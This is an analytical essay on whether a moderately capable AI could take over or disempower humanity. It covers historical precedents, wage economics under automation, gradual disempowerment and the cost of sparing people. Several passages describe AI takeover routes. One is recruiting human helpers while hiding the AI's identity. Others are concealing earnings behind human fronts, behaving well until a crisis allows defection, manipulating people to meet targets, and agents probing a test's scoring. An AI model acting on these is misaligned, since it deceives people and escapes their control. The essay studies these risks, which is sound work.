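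Recruiting on a large scale would also be hard to hide. Suppose one stranger in 1,000 agrees to help an AI, and one in 100 of the others reports the approach. To get 1,000 helpers, the AI would have to approach a million people, and about 10,000 would report it. Hiring people for ordinary jobs without telling them who the employer is would be much safer. A builder doesn't need to believe anything unusual to put up a data centre. The AI would have to risk telling the truth only to people whose work would make no sense otherwise.

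### Stalin and the conquistadors

Byrnes cites Stalin to argue that a person can rise to absolute power without superhuman ability, so an AI might too. People often object that we would catch an AI trying to seize power and shut it down. Byrnes replies that Stalin's colleagues could have caught and jailed him, but they didn't.

A critic answered that Stalin already had a lot of power as the Communist Party's General Secretary. Stalin was willing to wait, made and broke alliances when it suited him, and filled important posts with loyal people. He also took over a state that others had built, with a working army and industry. The critic expects a successful AI takeover to look much like this. So the example supports a slow takeover from inside an institution better than a quick one from outside, and it doesn't support a takeover by an AI that first destroys the economy.

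The comparison with Stalin also fails in other ways. His supporters could expect jobs and protection because he needed officials, while an AI's supporters would know that it might eventually replace them with machines. People might also be able to pause an AI, examine its thoughts or restore an earlier version of it, which Stalin's colleagues could not do to him. However, Stalin could attend only one meeting at a time and had to trust other people to carry out his orders, while an AI with millions of copies could advise every minister at once.

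Kokotajlo has also cited precedents in which small forces overcame much larger states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The Portuguese seized several major ports around the Indian Ocean during the same period. These invaders had better weapons and ships, but they were no more intelligent than the people they defeated.

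Both Spanish conquests depended on local people. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside Cortés because they hated Aztec rule. Smallpox also killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. These conquests support the case for an AI that rules through people, since it could also take sides in existing conflicts. The Portuguese victories are a weaker precedent for world domination, because Portugal held only a few ports and did not rule India.

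The Spaniards could also eat local food and receive reinforcements by sea. Even so, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro captured the emperor. An AI that relied on its opponents' power stations might not survive 40 years of resistance, because they could cut off its electricity.

The famous cases are the successful ones. In 1528 about 300 Spaniards marched into Florida under Pánfilo de Narváez, and only four are known to have survived. Most people who wanted to be dictators never gained power. History shows that an attacker doesn't need superhuman ability to take over a much larger society, but it doesn't show that the chances are good.

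### Why rule over living people could be existential

Turchin mentions the possibility of an AI ruling the world by enslaving people. Humanity would then survive, perhaps in large numbers. Permanent rule of this kind would still be an existential catastrophe, because the AI would make every later decision about how people lived and how many of them there were. Karnofsky expects that AIs able to defeat us would by default run the world entirely according to their own goals, which might have nothing to do with what people value.

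People might live fairly well under such a ruler if its goals happened to require healthy workers. But even after a comfortable century, they would have no way to correct it if it changed its treatment of them, or to stop it from replacing them when better robots arrived.

An AI's rule over people would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, and no human dictatorship has been. Dictators die, their successors quarrel, their soldiers change sides, or another country invades. An AI that ruled the whole world wouldn't grow old or have foreign enemies, and it could keep spare copies of itself. But as long as it needed human workers and guards, they could turn against it.

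Even a small yearly chance of revolt becomes a large one over centuries. If people had a 1% chance each year of overthrowing the AI for good, its rule would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. For a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about 0.07%. An AI that wanted to rule for that long would therefore have a strong reason to replace its guards with machines first, and its workers later.

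## Could AIs outcompete people for work and income?

If an AI can do a job more cheaply than a person, the employer and its competitors have a reason to use it. Millions of such decisions could leave AIs doing most of the world's work, even if no AI planned this and nobody used force. A moderately capable AI might be enough, since it would only have to do the work well enough at a lower price.

### Trading with something better at everything

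Economists have a standard argument that a person who is worse than a machine at every job can still find work. It rests on comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to David Ricardo in the early 19th century. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as making one thing requires them to give up different amounts of another.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 50 designs in an hour, and a person can produce 2 reports or half a design.

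| | Reports an hour | Designs an hour | Designs given up per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Person | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The AI writes reports 50 times faster than the person and makes designs 100 times faster. In an hour, the person can write 2 reports or make half a design. The AI can write 2 reports in 72 seconds, but it could make a whole design in that time. Both sides therefore gain if the person writes the 2 reports and trades them to the AI for more than half a design but less than a whole one.

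This is a good answer to the worry that people will have nothing useful to do, but it doesn't show how much they will earn. Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that a job can always exist if somebody will accept a low enough wage. That wage might not be enough to buy food.

### The ceiling on wages

Nobody needs to pay a person more for a report than the same report from an AI costs. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports an hour and a person writes 2. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, each of its reports costs 1 cent, so the person's work is worth 2 cents an hour. If computing becomes so scarce that an hour of the AI's time costs $100, the person's work is worth $2 an hour.

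Trade still works as Ricardo's theory predicts. At these prices, the person's 2 reports buy a whole design, while the person alone could have made only half a design in the hour. The person gets all the benefit of the trade but still earns too little to buy lunch.

In general, the most a person can earn per hour is

w = p × r

where *p* is the price of an AI-hour and *r* is the person's hourly output divided by the AI's, in whichever job makes that fraction largest. Here *r* is 0.02 for reports and 0.01 for designs, so the person should write reports. If someone needs *s* dollars an hour to live, their pay falls below subsistence when *p* is less than *s*/*r*. For example, a person who needs $20 a day and works eight hours has to earn $2.50 an hour. With an *r* of 0.02, that is possible only if an AI-hour costs at least $125.

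In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo derives the same rule from a model of the whole economy. Once AI can do all work, a person's pay is at most the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what they do. People therefore earn most in the jobs that take the most computing to reproduce.

Restrepo also explains why trade between countries can be a misleading comparison. Two countries of similar size may each specialise in one product. But if one is much bigger, it makes both products, and its costs determine what both are worth. An AI workforce that kept growing would eventually be like the big country. It would write plenty of reports itself, and the person would have to match its price.

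### Would scarce computing keep wages up?

Under this rule, expensive computing protects human wages, and Dwarkesh Patel thinks computing will become much more expensive. His *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) argues that a chip is worth more when the AI running on it is smarter. If a single H100, a common AI chip, could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at engineers' current pay. That is 15 times what it cost to rent when Patel wrote.

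Chipmakers can't increase supply quickly. Patel estimates that an AI company's computing power grows about threefold a year, through better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and production taken over from phones and other devices (1.8 times). The production left to take over will start to run out by the end of 2027, when AI will already be using most of the best production lines. Without that third source, supply would grow by only about 70% a year. Chip rental prices had already risen by more than 40% since February 2026, and Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the market rate for 110,000 chips.

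One objection is that ten million AI engineers would make engineering cheap, so a chip that did the work would no longer earn $250,000. Patel isn't sure this is right. Economists generally find that skilled immigrants don't lower wages in the long run, because specialisation and new ideas make everyone's labour more valuable. But Patel accepts that AI might add workers too quickly for this to hold.

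Even if Patel is right about the price of chips, wages also depend on how much computing each job takes. If a chip rents for $250,000 and replaces one engineer, it caps an engineer's pay at $250,000. If better software lets the same chip replace ten engineers at the same rent, the cap falls to $25,000.

So far, better software has affected the cost of AI far more than chip scarcity has. A 40% rise in the price of chips does little to offset the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to keep catching up quickly with the best current ones even during a shortage of computing. Scarcity could therefore protect people for a while in jobs that AIs have only just learned to do, but probably not for long after that. Patel also expects the shortage to end eventually, when robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

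### If machines could do every job

Economic models disagree about whether full automation would lower wages, mainly because they make different assumptions about what else is scarce.

Restrepo finds that total wages would not fall. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way. They could produce as much as they did before AI existed. If that were more than they added to the AI economy, moving them would raise the world's output. Restrepo assumes that markets are competitive and that production is already arranged to maximize output, so workers must be adding at least as much where they are. Workers in competitive markets are paid what they add, so their total wages can't be lower than before AI.

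This result applies to workers as a group, so some of them could still lose a lot. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need farmland and electricity, and would have to bid against the AI economy for both. Restrepo admits that the argument then no longer holds, though AI might also increase the supply of land and energy.

Barnett's pessimism is based on exactly those other inputs. It starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy,

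Y = A L^a K^b W^c

where *L* is the number of workers including AIs, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *W* is land or anything else that investment can't increase, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is *a* × Y/L.

To see how wages respond, we can use the made-up but reasonable values *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and assume that AIs increase the workforce 1,000-fold.

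| What grows 1,000-fold | Change in wages | Improvement in technology needed to cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers only | Fall by 94% | 16-fold |
| Workers and capital | Fall by 50% | 2-fold |
| Workers, capital and land | None | None |

The top row describes the danger in the short run, because companies can multiply AIs much faster than they can build railways and power stations. If robots can build factories as quickly as Binder calculates, the economy could move towards the second row within a decade or so. Barnett thinks new technology might well keep wages up for many years after full automation, but not forever, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. Even productivity growth of 1% a year couldn't continue for 30,000 years, because it would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹.

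AIs would also remove the limit on how far wages can fall. In a world of human workers, people die when they can't earn enough to eat, and the resulting shortage of labour pushes wages back up. An AI needs only energy and hardware, which might cost less than feeding a person. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

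Restrepo is optimistic about wages but not about workers' share of income. If total wages stay about the same while computing grows without limit, that share shrinks towards zero. For example, once the world has 99 times as much computing as it would take to replace every worker, workers receive at most 1% of all income. They might be no poorer than before, but total output would hardly fall if they stopped working.

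### People and horses

Horses are the usual example of workers replaced by machines. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes a fear common among the technologists Smith knows, that people will become "obsolete like horses" and live on welfare paid by the owners of AI. According to Binder, the economist Wassily Leontief also expected machines to replace human workers as they had replaced horses.

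People might keep paying other people for entertainment, sport and companionship, just as they still keep horses for pleasure. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that there are far fewer horses than before the car. No economic law guarantees that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay well.

Whether such work could pay well depends on why customers want a person. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for a missing human touch. A patient might prefer an AI therapist that knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. If so, the ceiling on wages applies to therapists too, although it may be high. The argument is less convincing for a football match or a friend's wedding speech, where the audience specifically wants a human. Computing can't replace that, so there is no ceiling, and pay depends on how much customers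 are willing to spend.

People could still spend a lot on one another's services. If the economy grew 20-fold and people spent 5% of their income this way, that spending would equal the output of the whole economy today. Binder similarly expects human services to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. But customers would need income to buy these services, and in a fully automated economy most income would come from owning machines.

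### Jobs in late 2026

AI's first effects on employment look positive, according to Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026), and there is no sign so far that AI is making large numbers of people unemployable. Early gains would be weak evidence about the long run, though. Binder expects a rush to build automated factories to draw more people into physical work at first, but that construction work would end once the factories are built.

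An earlier analysis from the Budget Lab at Yale, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the share of people in jobs highly exposed to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT came out. It also found no increase in the share of unemployed people who came from those jobs.

The clearest warning sign is unemployment among new graduates, which a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, puts at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points. Personnel managers told researchers that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and in jobs that companies decide not to fill, which wouldn't show up in layoff counts. But graduates also suffer first when hiring slows for other reasons, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

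AI can do many tasks without eliminating the jobs that contain them. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, US regulators have approved more than 500 AI imaging products, and hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, a radiologist compares them with the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, talks to other doctors and signs the report.

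Tadepalli (2026) explains in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that cheaper work can also create more demand for workers. Suppose AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan from ten minutes to four. If hospitals then order three times as many scans, they need 20% more hours from radiologists. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) distinguish AI's effect on the whole firm, which becomes more productive and can hire as a result, from its effect on particular workers, who may lose some of their tasks.

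This reassurance depends on each scan still needing some human work. If the radiologist's time per scan falls from four minutes to zero, hospitals need no radiologists, however many scans they order. Good wages in 2026 are weak evidence about wages after full automation. Restrepo shows that when software is the limiting factor, people who do the tasks that AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when AI can do the last of those tasks.

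### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and expect its main effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and the slower process in which the products spread and organisations change to fit them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of those limits.

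Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with more and more of each job consisting of controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that this forecast doesn't require AI to stop improving. Many obstacles to adopting AI lie in laws, habits and institutions. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

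Their view has shifted a little since then. At first they hardly discussed self-improving AI because they thought these outside obstacles would limit it. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Narayanan still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, but maintained that people and organisations will set the pace.

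Part of their reason is a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's project tested this by giving AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports that the agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering well, but the papers' human authors rejected both attempts because they added nothing new. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. Still, most office jobs include a good deal of open-ended work.

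Binder replies that slow adoption can only delay full automation, probably by a few years. Binder thinks an AI that can do a whole job is more like a skilled worker who has just arrived in the country than a new machine. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the most out of electric motors, but an AI worker could use the same email account and software as the person it replaced. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

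Binder's comparison would be strong for an AI that could take over a whole job, but few AIs can do that yet. Even the critique *AI is not normal technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. Their case is therefore good evidence that people will have years to adapt, but it gives little reason to think wages will hold up once AIs can do nearly everything.

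### Who owns the machines?

People could lose their wages and still become rich. Barnett notes that they might live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing, and suggests either taxing it to pay everyone an income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people. If a household's dividends grew at the same rate, $1,000 a year would become $8,000 after five years and $64,000 after ten. A household with no shares would receive no dividends. It would depend on a government or on the generosity of shareholders, and withholding its labour would give it no leverage if they stopped paying.

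The comparison with horses also fails here, because people own all the AIs that exist, while horses never owned the tractors that replaced them. Even if AIs earned all the income in the world, that income would go to their owners, so people would not yet have lost power along with their wages. Someone who lives on dividends can still vote, sell shares and replace a company's managers.

An AI would gain power from its work only if it controlled the money it earned. It could gain that control dishonestly, by hiding its earnings behind a human front, or openly, if owners let AIs decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest, and gradually stopped checking. Competition would encourage owners to do this, because approving every decision themselves would slow their companies down.

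## Would losing the economy lead to extinction?

People could lose their jobs to AI and still survive, so a good deal more has to go wrong before anyone dies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) briefly shows how this could happen in a flowchart, in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

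That version leaves out the owners, who would receive the income from the AIs' work. If a few of them kept it all and let everyone else starve, it would be one of the worst crimes in history, but humans would still be in charge. Economic competition threatens humanity as a whole only if owners and governments lose control too. It causes extinction only if whatever replaces them destroys something people can't live without.

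### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that people could lose control this way. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to run. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also just by being necessary. For example, a company has to pay its workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%.

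| | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Workers earn most of the income, so companies make what workers want to buy | AIs do the work and increasingly choose what to buy and where to invest |
| Culture | Ideas spread from person to person, so one that ruins its followers tends to die with them | AIs write, recommend and pass on ideas, including ones that harm people |
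| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI profits, and automated police and armies follow orders |

This can happen without anyone planning it, because competition pushes companies to let AIs make more decisions, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals.

The systems might fail to keep each other in check. If companies stopped needing workers, voters could make the government share out the profits, but companies that had grown rich on AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Sharing the profits would also leave people more dependent on the government than ever, with less influence over it. Citizens living on government payments would no longer support the government with their taxes, so it would have less to lose by ignoring them.

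The best evidence comes from "rentier states", countries that fund their governments with oil or gas revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments can act more independently of their citizens. In Qatar, for example, foreigners do most of the jobs and gas pays for much of the government. Citizens have little say over who rules them, but they are among the richest people in the world. This suggests that people whose work the government doesn't need may lose influence but keep their livelihoods. However, Qatar's rulers belong to the same society as its citizens, and a government run by AIs might have no such tie.

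The paper defines relative disempowerment as people staying comfortable but deciding less and less, and absolute disempowerment as people struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Relative disempowerment would already be an existential catastrophe if people could never reverse it.

### Good numbers and bad results

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a similar decline six years earlier, with a different cause. It starts by observing that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn to win votes for a candidate by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but it can't learn in the same way to help voters judge whether the candidate would make society better.

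AIs would therefore raise profits, reduce reported crime and increase the satisfaction reported in surveys. Eventually they would do it by manipulating customers, suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People would notice some of this and set better targets. But in time the system would become too complicated for them to correct, and the AIs they used to correct it would be pursuing measurable targets too. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

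On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people couldn't just undo the changes because they would have no other system to fall back on, and because AIs would be doing almost everything in the world and wouldn't want to go back.

The AIs in this scenario are only mildly misaligned. They pursue targets that people set, and they don't plot against anyone. They don't have to be exceptionally intelligent either, as long as human reasoning can't keep up with all of them together.

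### Companies with no people in them

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes the economic part of the story in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Technology companies sell software that does managers' jobs, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as mining, construction and utilities, start trading mainly with one another. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers, who get generous retirement packages.

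At first people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

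Critch varies the story. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, or banks may automate to avoid being left behind, but the ending stays the same because competition favours whoever automates most. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off for a while. Making one company or one AI safe might therefore change very little.

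In a faster version, a factory takes about six hours to build and produces five more factories a day. This version is much closer to nanotechnology than to Binder's automated economy, so only the slower versions apply to a moderately capable AI.

The slower versions don't fully explain how losing the economy would lead to extinction. A company that sold food would lose customers if it ruined the fields, so people's spending must first have become too small to matter to the companies. The production web must also pass Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, or its factories would stop when people starved. But the companies have a big advantage over an AI that plots in secret, because people would willingly build the self-sufficient industry for them.

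### A slow decline or a sudden break

These stories don't fit the usual picture of an existential catastrophe as a single event, which Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She defends the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms over a long time, such as misinformation, security weaknesses and economic instability. These harms wear down society's ability to recover, until some shock triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

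The accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment both describe slow processes, but they end differently. In Kasirzadeh's account, society breaks down. A collapse could also disable the AIs, and the survivors might then rebuild without them. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, society may keep improving by the usual measures while serving people less and less.

Christiano's second story combines a slow decline with a sudden breakdown. Some AIs seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes several automated systems fail at once, and the failures spread. Good behaviour no longer helps these AIs, so they stop behaving well. Afterwards, people have to deal with the damage and many capable AIs that they can't get rid of. This story requires AIs that are much more seriously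 misaligned than those in the first story and that keep running through the disaster.

Stories of gradual disempowerment also assume that people will put up with a lot. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these stories include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose jobs and influence may organise against the change, perhaps as soon as they expect it. Jedlička thinks the resulting conflict could be among the most serious disruptions. This is a good reason to doubt that society would lose power without resisting. But strikes and protests work best while employers and armies still need people, so the resistance would have to succeed early.

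### Would the owners lose control too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital. If AIs earn wages, competition between copies may keep those wages very low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. Competition doesn't force anyone to give AIs property, because an owner can let AIs run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

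Davidson concludes that if AIs are well aligned, the main danger is that a small group of people will gain enormous power. He can imagine everyone losing power even then, but guesses this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs.

Kulveit replied that people could keep formal power but lose real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Investors would also find it hard to keep their share of an economy that was changing very fast, and they own property only as long as a state enforces their rights.

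Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AIs violently taking over some countries and other countries then surrendering, which is an ordinary takeover.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt argued that the problem mostly disappears if AIs reliably do what their designers intend. In his view, powerful people would ask the AIs what was coming, and shareholders who learned that a change would leave them powerless would vote against it out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate with anyone. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building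 gold statues of AI gods.

Kulveit answered that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A government's AIs might be loyal to the government but not to any person in it. Byrnes worried that an AI that simply follows people's preferences won't make them wiser. A dangerous race would continue if half the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to it and the other half refused.

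These answers explain how people could make terrible decisions together, as they already do, but they don't explain very well why everyone would lose power. A bad policy that weakens one person often strengthens another.

Some people might also choose to hand over the world to AIs, even if those AIs were perfectly obedient. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity would gradually give up control and die out at 50%. He expects 1 to 10% of people to accept AIs as humanity's successors and to gain power by doing so. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to guess that 1 to 10% of AI developers are fine with human extinction. But saying this to a colleague is different from acting on it, and everyone else would have a strong motive to stop those who did.

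One reader of the essay objected that technology advanced enough for such an economy would probably kill everyone in some quicker way. Critch partly agreed, saying that if everyone were dead by 2035, AIs that had escaped human control would be the more likely cause.

Who ends up in control therefore depends heavily on what the AIs are trying to do.

| What the AIs try to do | Who probably ends up in control |
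| --- | --- |
| Carry out their owners' wishes | A small group of owners |
| Serve an institution | Perhaps nobody, although people still hold the offices |
| Score well on measurable targets | AIs, by degrees |
| Gain influence for themselves | AIs, perhaps suddenly |

Disempowerment doesn't require misaligned AIs, but it is much easier to explain with them, and mild misalignment may be enough. AIs that chase scores are plausible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to find out how a test was scoring them. The case for permanent disempowerment is therefore fairly strong if AIs come to do nearly all the work and mostly pursue measurable targets, but much weaker if they faithfully serve their owners.

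### Land, energy and heat

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control a growing share of the world's real resources. He thinks this is true even if the AIs aren't hostile, because they would compete with people for the same planet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need if serving machines paid better.

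The bidding for land, for example, could be uneven. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, so a hectare feeds about five people. If solar panels on the same hectare produced an average of 10 watts per square metre, they could run about 140 data-centre chips. Unless the five people owned the land or had money from elsewhere, they would have to outbid the chips' owner for it.

Machines could start with deserts, which are cheaper than farmland, but a fast-growing economy would soon fill them. The table shows what would happen if energy use, now about 20 terawatts, doubled every 1.2 years, the rate at which output could double in Binder's fully automated economy.

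| Growth in energy use | Years | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold | 3 | Solar farms about the size of the Sahara |
| 75-fold | 7 to 8 | Solar farms on all the world's land |
| 100-fold, from nuclear power | 8 | Waste heat that warms the planet about as much as doubling its carbon dioxide |
| 1,000-fold, from nuclear power | 12 | Ten times as much waste heat |

The years in the table are counted from full automation of the economy, which could itself take decades. Energy use might also grow more slowly than output, and machines could eventually move into space. But heat is a more convincing cause of extinction than most because, like the RAND team's greenhouse gases, it would reach people on remote islands too. Unlike an AI that made those gases in secret, a growing machine economy wouldn't have to hide anything. Of the resources Critch lists, oxygen is the least worrying,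 because burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up less than 1% of it.

People have done something similar to chimpanzees. There may have been a million chimpanzees in 1900, and there are perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 today. People cleared forests for farms and timber, hunted chimpanzees for meat and spread diseases to them. Nobody planned the decline, and most countries where chimpanzees live have laws against killing them.

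Humans' treatment of chimpanzees shows how a more powerful species can devastate a weaker one without wanting to. It is a weaker example of extinction, since chimpanzees still exist, partly because some people like them enough to pay for reserves. Unlike chimpanzees, people also own the land and, because they are building the AIs, have some part in deciding what the AIs will want.

### Would law and trade protect people?

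People might not have to be useful to survive if they had enforceable rights. In a separate discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter noted that the law protects individual Americans from murder and theft even though the rest of society is far more powerful than any of them. The law might protect people from AIs in the same way.

AIs could have their own reasons to support such a law, since they would want others to honour contracts with them and could lose more than they gained in a war. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses AIs asking for the right to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. An AI with those rights could get much of what it wanted by trading, so it would have less reason to take things by force.

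Ian Turner, another commenter, asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He was talking about superintelligent AIs. Moderately capable AIs would be much closer to us in ability, and they would begin in a world that already had human courts and police.

The Native nations of North America may be a better comparison, because they were as intelligent as the settlers and had signed treaties with them. The United States broke many of those treaties when its citizens wanted the land. The nations survived but lost most of their territory. This suggests law protects weaker groups only while stronger ones have a reason to respect it.

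Even if everyone obeyed the law and honored their contracts, people could still starve. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, about a million people died while Ireland continued to export food. If AIs bought up farmland at market prices, only people with savings, land or a government willing to help them would be safe.

The hope that AIs will trade peacefully also conflicts with Davidson's expectation that people will stay rich because AIs won't own anything. AIs have more reason to keep the peace if they can own things. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author expected people's refusal to grant AIs rights to be the first safeguard to fail. People would then depend on taxing the AIs, and on keeping enough political power to do it.

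### What would it cost to spare people?

AIs that took control might leave people alone, but Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives several reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would not. It could burn living things for energy. It could surround the sun with machines that collected its light, which would freeze the Earth. People might also build another superintelligence to compete with it, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Soares responds to the objection that people still keep horses by saying that some people like horses, and that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people in that way.

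Christiano replied that a very powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A slight preference for either keeping people alive or killing them would matter more than such a small gain. People, for comparison, spend far more than a trillionth of their income on protecting nature.

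Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like people. But he suspected it would then replace us with an improved imitation, which he would still count as killing us. He said his essay was only about AIs that didn't care at all.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely reason was a war between AIs, in which taking resources from people could help one side win even if it gained the AIs nothing overall. Weak AIs might also kill many people during the takeover because they couldn't be sure of controlling them otherwise. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. That implies a one in three chance of extinction given such a takeover, though the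 commenter later lowered both estimates.

A moderately capable AI couldn't surround the sun, and it would gain little by burning living things. By Soares's rough figure, the living things in a square metre contain about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. But sparing people would take a larger share of this AI's resources than of a more powerful one's. If basic food costs $1 a day per person, feeding 8.2 billion people costs about $3 trillion a year, or nearly 3% of the world's output today. The economy would have to double about 25 times before that fell to one part in a billion. An AI that was fighting rivals or still feared a human revolt might not want to spend 3%.

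Saving the species would be far cheaper than saving everyone. Suppose it cost $1 million a year to keep one person alive in a sealed, cooled shelter. Supporting 5,000 people, roughly enough to revive the species, would then cost $5 billion a year, less than 0.01% of the world's output today. Humanity would go extinct only if no AI or rich owner anywhere were willing to spend that much, or if someone destroyed every shelter. This makes extinction much less likely than mass death if AIs gain control gradually and care mostly about other things. But the people in the shelters would have no way to regain control, so their survival would still leave humanity in an existential catastrophe.

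## Would a weaker AI be noticed and stopped?

Nearly every route to catastrophe described so far takes time. An AI has to earn money, recruit helpers, break into computers or wait while people build robots, and someone might catch it at any point. A superintelligence might be able to act once, too fast for anyone to respond, but an AI only slightly better than people at taking power would have to take many visible steps and would need a lot of luck.

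Mennen acknowledged that an AI attempting takeover without an intelligence explosion would be more likely to fail than a superintelligence. It would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so any advantage it gained would probably be less decisive. Containment, which Mennen thought pretty much hopeless against a superintelligence, might work against this weaker AI. Its abilities would also grow slowly enough for people to see the danger coming and perhaps deal with it at the last minute. It would probably also have rivals at about the same level.

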